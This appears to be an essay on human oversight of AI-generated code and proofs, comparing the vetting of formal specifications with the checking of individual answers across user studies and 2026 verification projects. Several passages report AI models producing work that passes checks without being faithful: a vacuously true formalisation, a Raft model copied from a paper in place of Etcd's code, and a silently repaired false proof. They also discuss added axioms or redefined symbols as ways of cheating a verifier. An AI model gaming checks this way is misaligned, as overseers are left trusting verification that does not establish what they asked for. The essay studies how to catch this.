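An obvious remedy is to have people work through examples before they decide. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up, also titled *STL*. Their 55 participants, again mostly from the general public, each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

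One group had to draw three routes that satisfied a specification and won before they could approve it, or one route that satisfied it and lost before they could reject it. A second group did the same but received software feedback on whether each route satisfied the specification. A control group gave their answers without having to draw routes.

Accuracy was 65% overall, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The scoring may have hidden some benefit, since participants in the group with feedback could give up after three failed attempts and guess, and the researchers counted every such guess as wrong. But the exercise was also weak, because participants who had misjudged a specification as safe could draw their three winning routes and approve it. Three winning routes are almost no evidence that a specification is valid, although a single losing route proves that it is invalid.

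The machine would be more useful if it searched for the losing route. In this game it could do so by itself, because the rules define winning exactly. Real projects often have no such definition, which is why people write a specification. But a machine can still generate an example of behavior that the draft allows, and a person can judge whether it is acceptable.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies this approach fully. Its system is for users who know what behaviour they want but can't write it in temporal logic. They label example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, when they can, answer questions in plain language. The system may start with millions of possible formulas, and each label eliminates those inconsistent with it. If every label eliminated half of the remaining formulas, 20 labels would narrow a million formulas to one.

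People who label runs don't have to read the formulas, but each label matters more, because a single wrong one eliminates the right formula unless the system allows for mistakes. Someone who labels 95% of runs correctly has only about a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers to approve tests, also relies on people being better at judging examples than general rules.

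Models can now translate a formula back into prose well and with little effort, but the evidence that this helps people judge the formula is poor. The English versions in the first capture-the-flag experiment did not improve accuracy. Hurley and colleagues decided against using prose because earlier research on Z had found that prose encourages everyday reasoning where the task requires strict logic. The translations in these experiments followed the structure of the formula closely. A model could instead explain what the formula permits, perhaps with a surprising example, which these experiments did not test.

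Reviewers could also use a model to rank candidate invariants, so that they check the doubtful ones before they get tired. Hellendoorn and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate from a method's code whether an invariant is valid. Given one valid and one invalid invariant from their hand-labelled set, it ranked the valid one higher about 83% of the time. A version given only the invariant did so 61% of the time, where chance is 50%.

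Staats and colleagues suggested having the tool explain why it proposed each invariant, so that people could spot gaps in the argument. Language models can easily write such explanations, but they help only if the explanations for wrong constraints are noticeably worse than those for right ones. A fluent model may well write equally convincing explanations for both.

### Students and experts

Nearly all of these participants were students or members of the public, and they were working on unfamiliar material. The experiments give only limited support for the idea that professionals would do much better.

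Experience did not predict who did well in the Staats experiment, where the students ranged from undergraduates to people with several years in industry. Greenman and colleagues found the same kinds of error among researchers as among students. In the first capture-the-flag experiment, familiarity with formal methods had a correlation of only 0.28 with higher scores. The Z research is the main evidence that long experience matters.

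Hellendoorn and colleagues' raters worked in conditions much closer to a careful code review. Each had at least five years of experience and could read the documentation, the surrounding class and the methods that called the one in question. Two people judged each invariant independently. They disagreed on about 25 of the 499, often over whether an invariant was relevant, and resolved all but four. These results are far more consistent than the students', but raters can agree and still be wrong. Two people who both fail to think of pushing `null` onto a stack will agree that the invariant is correct. The researchers thought they had probably counted slightly too many invariants as valid.

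Motivation also differs. Siu and colleagues paid participants 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores, so a wrong approval lost them only that payment and perhaps the bonus. An engineer who approves a bad specification for a real robot may be held responsible if it causes an accident, but may also have a deadline and several hundred more candidates to read.

The candidate invariants have changed too. Staats and colleagues identified the false ones partly by running much longer tests. A current system could run those tests, or a verifier, before a person saw any candidates, so many of the invariants that fooled the students would never reach a reviewer. Those that did would mostly be true of the code, and the reviewer would have to decide whether they were what somebody wanted. The students did not have to make that judgement, because the researchers had told them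 to assume that the program was right.

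## Is it easier to vet constraints than to check answers?

A person supervising an AI system can read its answers or vet the constraints that a machine will apply to those answers. Cok and Johnson assumed that correcting a draft specification takes less work than writing one. This doesn't settle whether vetting constraints is easier than reading answers, because reading answers doesn't require writing a specification. They also gave no data for the assumption, or for their claim that a tool would save users a lot of thought even if it could draft only the simpler half of the specifications.

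### The case for vetting constraints

Some answers can't be checked one at a time. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. If the function returns 0.83, nobody can tell whether that is right. But anyone who knows the distribution can approve the constraint "every number is positive" in a few seconds, and a machine can then apply it to a million draws. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe how an agent running on Claude tested this constraint and found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers.

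Even when people can check answers, they have to check each new one, but they only have to read a constraint once. Lahiri argues that a single well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which makes review manageable. A constraint can also be far shorter than the work it governs. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line, but its proof is very long. The same hope motivates Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

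The answer also depends on how well people would check the answers without constraints, and many developers already accept AI-written code almost unread. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team instead agrees on statements of intent, such as "only admin accounts get admin tokens", and two reviewers must approve them. The software turns what it can into a formal specification, and a verifier checks the agent's code against it. A diagram of the process shows a long review shrinking to a short one, but according to its caption, the widths are illustrative and not measured.

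### The case for checking answers

A short constraint can depend on a long definition. In one exercise from Faria and colleagues, a method counts the distinct values in a sorted array. The human-written postcondition requires the count to equal the size of the set of the array's elements. Claude Opus 4.5 instead required the count to equal `CountDistinctSeq(a[..])`. To understand this, the reader has to look up `CountDistinctSeq`, a recursive function that compares the last two elements, adds 1 if they differ, drops the last element and repeats. The two postconditions are equivalent for sorted arrays, but vetting Claude's takes about as much thought as checking a program that counts distinct values, because the definition is more or less such a program.

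Such cases were rare, occurring in three of the 110 programs, although another eight generated contracts were more complex than the human ones. Vetting contracts may save little reading when functions are short. The programs total 2,505 lines of code, and the human-written annotations add another 1,211. A person vetting the contracts can skip the loop invariants and other helpers, but the contract of a ten-line function still may not be much shorter than the function.

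General statements also cover odd cases without mentioning them, and many of the students who vetted Daikon's invariants made mistakes because they missed such cases. Almost anybody would approve the constraint "Easter falls on a Sunday". But when Claude tested it on the Python library dateutil, the `easter` function failed for some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The function can return the date in the old Julian calendar, while Python works out weekdays by the modern one. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code rests on an unstated assumption like this, only its maintainers can decide the right constraint.

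Even the person with authority over the requirements may not know them in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this with EvalGen, a tool that helps people set up automatic checks on a language model's outputs. A model suggests criteria for a good output and writes checks for each one. The user grades some outputs by hand, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best agree with the grades. The nine practitioners in the study needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, and changed them as they went. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a user had seen.

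A user who had vetted the criteria without looking at any outputs would probably have approved a list they later disagreed with. This is a good reason to look at some outputs before approving constraints, though not necessarily all of them.

Old software raises a similar problem, because its users come to rely on quirks that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the service that connects customers' programs to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but a complete definition of "correct" would have been hard to write. So the company used the old service as the reference, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the two versions.

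This avoided writing a detailed specification, but "the new service behaves like the old one" is still a constraint, and it takes almost no time to vet. The old service's behaviour supplies all the detail, including any bugs.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that vetting a specification takes 240 minutes and checking one answer takes 20. These figures are invented, as are the others in this calculation unless they come with a source. If the machine's time costs nothing, the two methods take equally long at

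$$\frac{240}{20} = 12 \text{ answers},$$

and vetting is quicker from the thirteenth answer on. With 100 answers, direct checking takes 2,000 minutes, more than eight times as long as vetting.

False alarms raise the break-even point because somebody has to investigate them. Let $V$ be the time it takes to vet the specification and $c$ the time it takes to check one answer. If a share $q$ of the answers sets off a false alarm, and each alarm takes $a$ minutes to investigate, vetting saves time when

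$$n > \frac{V}{c - qa}.$$

If the constraints raise false alarms on one answer in ten and each takes an hour to investigate, the break-even point rises from 12 answers to about 17. If they raise false alarms on one answer in three, vetting never saves time, because the investigations take as long as checking every answer.

An hour per alarm is realistic. Maaz and colleagues sent their highest-priority bug reports to three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug. Maaz and colleagues then reviewed the reports again. Their agent had produced 984 reports in its first run on more than 100 Python packages. Of the 50 they selected and checked by hand, 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. Having a model score the reports helped a lot, since 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

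If the user revises the criteria three times and each revision takes another hour to vet, the break-even point in the original example rises to 21 answers. Revisions can also slow direct checking, because a user who changes the criteria halfway through may have to reread the earlier answers.

The two methods also fail differently. Suppose that 10 of the 100 answers are wrong for the same reason, and that a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the problem each time they look for it, whether in an answer or in the specification. If they miss it in the specification, all ten wrong answers pass.

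| | Checking every answer | Vetting one specification |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,000 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Average number of wrong answers accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no wrong answer passes | 11% | 80% |
| Chance that all ten pass | 1 in 10 million | 20% |

The average number of wrong answers is the same, but an error in the specification recurs in every answer. Someone who can tolerate a few wrong answers but not ten should therefore be wary of relying on the specification alone, even though it is more likely to stop every wrong answer.

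The table exaggerates the difference because the first column assumes that misses are independent. A person who doesn't notice that one program mishandles an empty list will probably not notice it in the next program either. An error in a specification also takes less work to fix, since the machine can recheck all 100 answers against the corrected version.

A supervisor can use some of the time saved for spot checks, to guard against a bad specification. Vetting the specification and checking 40 of the 100 answers takes 1,040 minutes, about half as long as checking them all. If the specification has let all ten wrong answers through, the spot checks have about a 98% chance of catching at least one, again assuming independence.

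### Experiments with people

The ideal experiment would give some people constraints to vet and others the answers to check, then compare their times and errors. The TiCoder and Dafny experiments come close, but each measures something slightly different.

TiCoder starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "find the shared elements from two lists". A model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder gives priority to tests on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether each one is right. Lahiri gives this example:

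| First list | Second list | Proposed result | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | Yes |
| [1, 2, 2] | [2, 2, 3] | [2, 2] | No |

The "no" means the user wants each shared value only once, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. Their cognitive load also fell significantly, and most preferred working with the tool.

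This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear which side of the argument it supports. A test is a constraint on a single input, and approving it means checking one small answer. The developers never had to decide whether a general statement held for every pair of lists. TiCoder helps by choosing which answers are worth a person's attention, but if all the candidates make the same mistake, they don't disagree and it has nothing to ask about.

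The Dafny study, by Faria and colleagues, had only seven participants, all master's students with six weeks' experience of the language. Each had to add the contracts, loop invariants and other annotations that the verifier needed to six short programs, such as selection sort and a test for prime numbers. They did three by hand and three with an assistant that used language models to draft the annotations. One group used the assistant for the programs that the other group did by hand. Each program had a 15-minute limit.

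| | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85.7% | 42.1% |
| Average time | 6.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

The design implies 21 attempts under each condition. The first success rate matches 18 out of 21, but no whole number out of 21 gives 42.1%. Eight out of 19 does, so the researchers may have manually excluded two attempts.

The study is good evidence that models make it quicker to produce a specification. It is much weaker evidence about vetting, because the researchers supplied tests that would pass only if the contracts were right. A student could have accepted the assistant's draft without reading it, as long as it passed the verifier and the tests. The study also had no group that only checked whether the programs worked, which might have been quicker than either method for a ten-line selection sort.

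### When a model checks the answers

A model can check answers, so people no longer have to choose between vetting constraints and checking every answer themselves. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested this on *logic bugs*, where software breaks implicit rules about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest ones worked best.

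Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies two of the methods as the most successful. In agentic code review, a model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In informal correctness proofs, it tries to prove that the program is correct and treats each step that fails as a possible bug. The researchers tried them on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed:

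| Method | Bugs found, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 |
| Informal proofs | 8 |
| Informal proofs, given the invariants the code should satisfy | 21 |

Code review found about half of the bugs without anyone stating or vetting a constraint. But the last row suggests that the right invariants are very valuable. The model missed 13 bugs when it had to infer what the code should do, and none when it had the invariants.

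Faisal doesn't say who wrote those invariants. If the writer had the known bugs in mind, the invariants may have led the model to the right part of the code. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that a model can propose the right invariants, or that a person could pick them out of a long list of candidates.

A model that reads code directly can also find bugs faster than older tools. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search for bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The author began with fuzzers, which automatically generate large numbers of test inputs. Once the fuzzers needed hours to find anything new, the author asked Claude to have 50 agents at a time read a compiler's code, and they found a bug every four minutes. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because the fuzzers had already found the bugs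 that were easiest for them to find.

When the aim is to find bugs, nobody has to vet the constraints in advance, because a developer can check each reported bug in the code itself, whether or not the formal model is accurate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise some of the company's code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. A false constraint may waste an hour of a developer's time, and a missing one may leave a bug unfound.

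The constraints need vetting when someone wants to accept unread work because it satisfies them. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, point out that Cherny's exercise couldn't show that the code was correct. The designers of PDD Kit consider approval under a wrong specification worse than no approval, because it looks like assurance.

### One rule, 1,276 specifications

The work of vetting falls much further if a single approved rule can generate many specifications. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applied this idea to translating all 1,276 formal statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. Each translation needs its own specification, because the claim that "this Lean statement means the same as that Rocq statement" is different for each pair.

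Theorem Labs wrote a *specification generator*, a program that takes any Rocq statement and produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. People have to vet the generator but not the 1,276 theorems. For each statement, the process works as follows:

1. The generator produces the theorem.
2. A model translates the statement into Lean.
3. A converter turns the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
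4. A model tries to prove that the two versions are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the required theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions.

The models completed 1,237 translations without help. Six very difficult statements blocked the rest, and solving those six took about 15 hours of human work. The models then finished the other 33. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. But the 15 hours don't include designing or vetting the generator, and Theorem Labs gives no figure for that work, so nobody can work out the break-even point from these results.

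Vetting the generator means deciding whether its definition of "equivalent" is right, and this is harder than it sounds. The standard definition says that two types $A$ and $B$ are equivalent if functions convert each into the other and back without losing anything:

$$\text{from}(\text{to}(a)) = a, \qquad \text{to}(\text{from}(b)) = b.$$

This works well for types of data. But in these languages a statement is also a type, whose members are its proofs, and Lean treats all proofs of a statement as identical. Every true statement therefore has exactly one member, so any two true statements are equivalent. Under this definition, "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "2 = 2", and "True" would be a valid translation of a proved theorem that a compiler is correct.

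Theorem Labs therefore requires the parts of a statement to correspond as well. If a statement has the form $F(A, B)$, its translation must have the form $F'(A', B')$, where $A'$ and $B'$ are equivalent to $A$ and $B$. In addition, for every $C$, $C'$, $D$ and $D'$,

$$(C \cong C') \to (D \cong D') \to \big(F(C, D) \cong F'(C', D')\big).$$

In words, $F$ and $F'$ must give equivalent results whenever their inputs are equivalent, and not just for the inputs in this particular statement.

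The grader also has to block a subtler trick, in which a translation introduces a contradiction. A Rocq source may assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without constructing them. A translation could define the real numbers as the empty set while still assuming that they include at least one number. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including that any two statements are equivalent.

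A reviewer could easily have approved the looser definition, since it is the standard one, and the same gap would then have affected translations throughout the book. This is the recurring error from the break-even calculation on a larger scale. But a rule that covers 1,276 cases justifies far more careful vetting than anyone could give each case.

The method needs an original to compare with. If a Rocq statement is wrong, the generator requires the Lean version to be wrong in the same way. Theorem Labs lists other tasks whose result should behave like something that already exists, such as making a program faster or reorganising its code. Its researchers also expect much of the work on new features in large programs to consist of such transformations. Somebody still has to say what a feature with no predecessor should do.

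### When each is easier

Vetting a constraint is easier than checking answers when the same constraint applies to many answers and is settled before they arrive. It also helps if the constraint refers to something people already trust, such as when a new version of a service must match the old one. If the constraint introduces its own definitions, they have to be short enough for the person vetting it to read too. Theorem Labs' translations meet most of these conditions, although judging the definition of equivalence takes expertise.

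Checking answers is easier when there are only a few, when each is short, or when people recognise a good answer but can't say in advance what makes it good. Someone who needs one program to rename the photographs in a folder can run it on a copy and look at the result. Writing and vetting a specification would take longer and might still miss what the person cares about.

Many jobs fall between these cases. For them, the experience of EvalGen's users suggests that a person can sensibly start by looking at a small batch of answers to find out what they want, then vet the constraints, and later check a random sample of the answers that passed.

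How much time this saves depends on how much of the checking the constraints replace. The break-even point is 12 answers only if nobody reads an answer that has passed. If the constraints cover only part of what matters and a person still spends 15 minutes on each answer instead of 20, they save five minutes per answer and the break-even point rises to 48. GitHub Next expects people to keep judging what makes software a delight to use, which is hard to write as a constraint.

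## What happened in projects where people checked the specification and not the result?

In 2026, several teams had AI agents write proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. People vetted the statements being proved, and a computer checked the proofs. What people had to vet ranged from one line of mathematics to thousands of lines of definitions.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how hard it is to check a long proof by reading it. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles published a corrected 129-page proof in 1995.

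In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, gave only occasional instructions about what to prove next. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Reading it without a break at one line per second would take five months.

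Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip all of this and read the statement, which amounts to:

$$\forall n \ge 3,\ \forall a, b, c \in \mathbb{N},\quad (a \ne 0 \land b \ne 0 \land c \ne 0) \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Even a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes some care. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement has to exclude it, or $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ would be a counterexample. Forgetting this condition would do little harm, because the statement would be false and the proof would fail. Adding an unnecessary condition, such as requiring $n$ to be even, would be more dangerous, because Lean would still accept the proof even though the theorem would be weaker than Fermat's.

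The symbols also have to mean what they appear to mean. Redefining `^` in one of the agents' files would change the claim without changing its text, as with `Sorted` in the Dafny contracts. A *comparator* is a program that guards against this by checking whether the statement the AI proved is the same as one people already trust, including the definitions they depend on. Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved that statement.

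As in Dafny, a model could also cheat by adding unproved assumptions, called *axioms* in Lean. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. A second, independently written checker accepted the proof.

The agents had to define many advanced concepts. Nobody has to vet these helper definitions to trust the final theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community effort to formalise the theorem, told Anthropic that such work is now robust enough to build on, but anyone who does so has to check the definitions they reuse.

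### A paper with no ready-made statement

Anthropic could rely on a statement that other people had written and vetted years earlier, but Succinct, a cryptographic software company, had no comparable statement for its new method, VEIL. VEIL adds privacy to *proof systems*, which let one computer convince another that it did a calculation correctly. With VEIL, the second computer learns nothing else about the calculation, a property called *zero-knowledge*. This guarantee depended on about 30 pages of arguments that had not been peer reviewed.

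Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company formalised the paper's main theorems in Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the proofs largely on their own. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. For a complete cryptographic protocol, these definitions and statements can run to a thousand lines.

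Claude's definitions usually worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time making them readable. Claude could not formalise "interactive protocol", so people designed that definition by hand.

Some errors were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly got "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order, which is like confusing these two statements:

$$\forall\ \text{lock}\ \exists\ \text{key}: \text{the key opens the lock}$$

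$$\exists\ \text{key}\ \forall\ \text{lock}: \text{the key opens the lock}$$

"A single key opens every lock" is a much stronger claim than "every lock has a key." If a specification makes the stronger claim by mistake in a theorem's conclusion, the theorem may be impossible to prove. If the mistake is in an assumption, the proof may succeed but apply to far fewer cases.

Claude also defined dishonest participants who lacked some of the information a real attacker would have at that point in the protocol. Goldweber and colleagues found the same kind of mistake, an attacker who is too weak, in the blockchain specification.

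The team had told Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit instructions, and never caught it adding axioms or taking other shortcuts. When a mistaken definition weakened a theorem, Claude would still prove the stronger version inside the proof, although the weaker one would have been easier. But the published theorem would still have been the weak one, so somebody had to notice the mistake in the definition.

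The work exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed that one of the protocols leaked no information. The protocol was only "statistically" zero-knowledge, meaning it could leak a negligible amount. According to Dalal, this makes no difference to practical versions of the protocol.

Dalal judged that checking Claude's definitions and statements by hand was significantly easier than checking every argument in the paper. This is one team's impression, without timings for either task, and it doesn't count the work of refining the definitions. The whole project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, which is far less than the usual factor of ten but probably still much longer than a referee would spend reading the paper.

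The team now recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and using a model only for the proofs. If that advice holds more generally, drafts from a model save little time at the stage where people do most of the work. A better display may help more, since the team found most of the problems only after Claude built a page showing the English theorems beside the Lean code.

The Ethereum Foundation has also discovered gaps in the formal verification of SP1, another of Succinct's systems, so even a finished verification may need another review.

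### Turning tests into theorems

People can avoid much of this work by reusing something that already expresses what they want. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem Labs, the company behind *lf-lean*, did this with 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software to look for crashes. Each library in the project comes with small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library's functions.

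These test programs became the specifications. A fuzzer tries some inputs, while a theorem can cover all of them up to a size limit. For a test program $P$, the theorem is roughly

$$\forall x,\quad \text{size}(x) < 64\ \text{MB} \Rightarrow P(x)\ \text{exits normally}.$$

Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on every input below 64 MB, and it found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). No fuzzer could try every input below 64 MB, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

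A reviewer can understand this property in seconds and will hardly ever object to it. But it is weak, because an image library that turned every picture upside down would satisfy it, and so would a compression library that destroyed its data. The property also covers only the functions that the test programs call.

The description of the computer is harder to vet. A proof about compiled code needs a definition of what each processor instruction does and how the operating system responds to requests. The project used models of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. If the model of an instruction is wrong, the theorem does not describe a real machine. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor, so they run different compiled code from the code Claude verified.

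### The Signal protocol

Google DeepMind tried to verify much more demanding properties of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. One, *forward secrecy*, means that someone who steals a user's keys today still can't read earlier messages. Another, *post-compromise security*, means that a conversation becomes private again after an attacker has temporarily broken into a device. To state either property exactly, somebody has to define what the attacker can see and do, and which keys have leaked and when.

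In the system DeepMind used, described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one agent drafts the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks each step, verifies it against the approved specification. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

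In a four-week project, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of ARM processor instructions, which people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the proof's length, but it would still fill nearly 900 pages at 30 lines a page.

The agents also audited the proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for a person to look at again. If that means 1% of the proof, it is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the length of the trusted part. A person who reads only the marked passages also relies on the agents to have marked the right ones.

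The researchers also tested their specification on software that should fail it. They put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into test versions of the program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that machine-checked proofs showed each bug violated one of the security theorems. This is the mutant test for completeness, using real bugs instead of artificial ones. However, the researchers tested only two bugs, and people already knew how to describe both.

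The theorems cover only a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages, so they don't show that Signal as a whole is secure. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) lists what the proof leaves out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and attacks that work out secrets from a device's timing or power use. The proof also assumes the underlying cryptographic methods are sound. A person vetting the work has to decide whether these omissions matter for the intended use.

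### How much people still had to read

| Project | What the machine checked | What people had to vet or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | One short theorem, already in Mathlib, and three standard axioms |
| VEIL | Proofs of the main theorems of a paper with about 30 pages of arguments | Definitions and theorem statements, which can reach a thousand lines |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | 180 million lines | One simple property, 239 existing test programs, and models of the processor and operating system |
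| Signal | 6.5 million lines | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions |

In all four projects, people could know that the theorems followed from their definitions and assumptions without reading the proofs, but they had to read or trust the definitions and assumptions themselves. How much they had to read depended much more on the number of new concepts in the statement than on the length of the proof. The longest proofs in the table establish one of the simplest properties. Stating Fermat's theorem takes only arithmetic, which Mathlib had already defined, while a statement about Signal needs a definition of an attacker.

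A specification is easier to vet when it stays close to something experts already know. Microsoft's verification of its cryptographic library SymCrypt starts from published standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* notes that finished cryptographic code rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard. If the specification has the same structure as the standard, a cryptographer can compare the two line by line and rely on the proof to show that the optimised code matches the specification.

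A proof about software may also fail to cover the real program. Tolmach and Klaus warn against having an AI model rewrite a program in a formal language and then proving things about the rewritten version. In one benchmark they describe, Claude had to write a formal model of how the program Etcd implements the Raft algorithm. It essentially returned the formal model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such formal models scored almost 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

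The OSS-Fuzz and Signal projects avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled programs themselves. In exchange, people had to trust a model of the processor. That is usually a good trade, because many proofs can share the same model, and engineers can test it by running programs on a real chip and comparing the results.

### Rules for a chatbot's answers

Programs and Lean proofs are already in an exact language, but most of what a chatbot writes is not. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service is designed for this case. A company supplies a policy document, a model turns it into logical rules, and the company's experts vet the rules. The software then tests the chatbot's answers against those rules.

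Suppose a policy reads "Employees qualify for parental leave after 12 months." A model might draft the rule

$$\text{months} \ge 12 \Rightarrow \text{qualifies}.$$

This is true, and an expert could easily approve it. But like GPT-4's common-elements specification, it needs "if and only if". As written, it doesn't stop the chatbot from telling someone who joined five months ago that they qualify.

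Even with the right rule, the software has to translate each answer into logic before it can apply the rule. If an employee writes that they have been with the company "about a year", the software has to choose a number of months, and either 11 or 12 would be reasonable. The expert has vetted the rules but not this translation, which happens again in every chatbot conversation and could also need a human check.

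### The Navier–Stokes proof on paper and in Lean

Translation is also the main issue in a dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean files as formalizations of the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper.

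Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean check as evidence for the argument in the paper. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong.

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't match the written proof it was meant to translate. Suppose people have vetted a formal theorem $X'$, and a model has to translate a written proof $Y$ into Lean. In the usual guess-and-check loop, the model revises its attempt, $Y'$, until Lean accepts it as a proof of $X'$. Nothing in this loop compares $Y'$ with $Y$. If $Y$ contains a mistake, a faithful translation will fail, so the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

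Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a school-level theorem:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a false proof that factorises the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. At $x = 0$ the false factorisation gives −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, so the successful check did not show that the original argument was valid.

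A repair of this kind does no harm to the theorem, but the same habit is dangerous when a model translates a statement. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, where a model had to formalise the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean will accept a proof of it. In another study they cite, an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

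The Navier–Stokes mismatches are in the steps of the proof. In one, the paper solves an equation for an unknown function and bounds the solution's first $m$ derivatives using $m + 4$ derivatives of the known function $F$. The corresponding Lean theorem needs $m + 5$.

The paper's reasoning breaks $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$ that consists of two whole numbers. If $F$ has $m + 4$ bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation can multiply this by up to $(1+|k|)$, and taking $m$ derivatives can multiply it by up to $(1+|k|)^m$. Leaving out constants, the result is

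$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} \cdot (1+|k|) \cdot (1+|k|)^m = (1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so $m + 4$ derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a slightly different argument that gives an exponent of −4 and requires one more derivative. The functions are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so the extra derivative always exists. The paper's claim is stronger than the one Lean checked, but the short calculation supports it.

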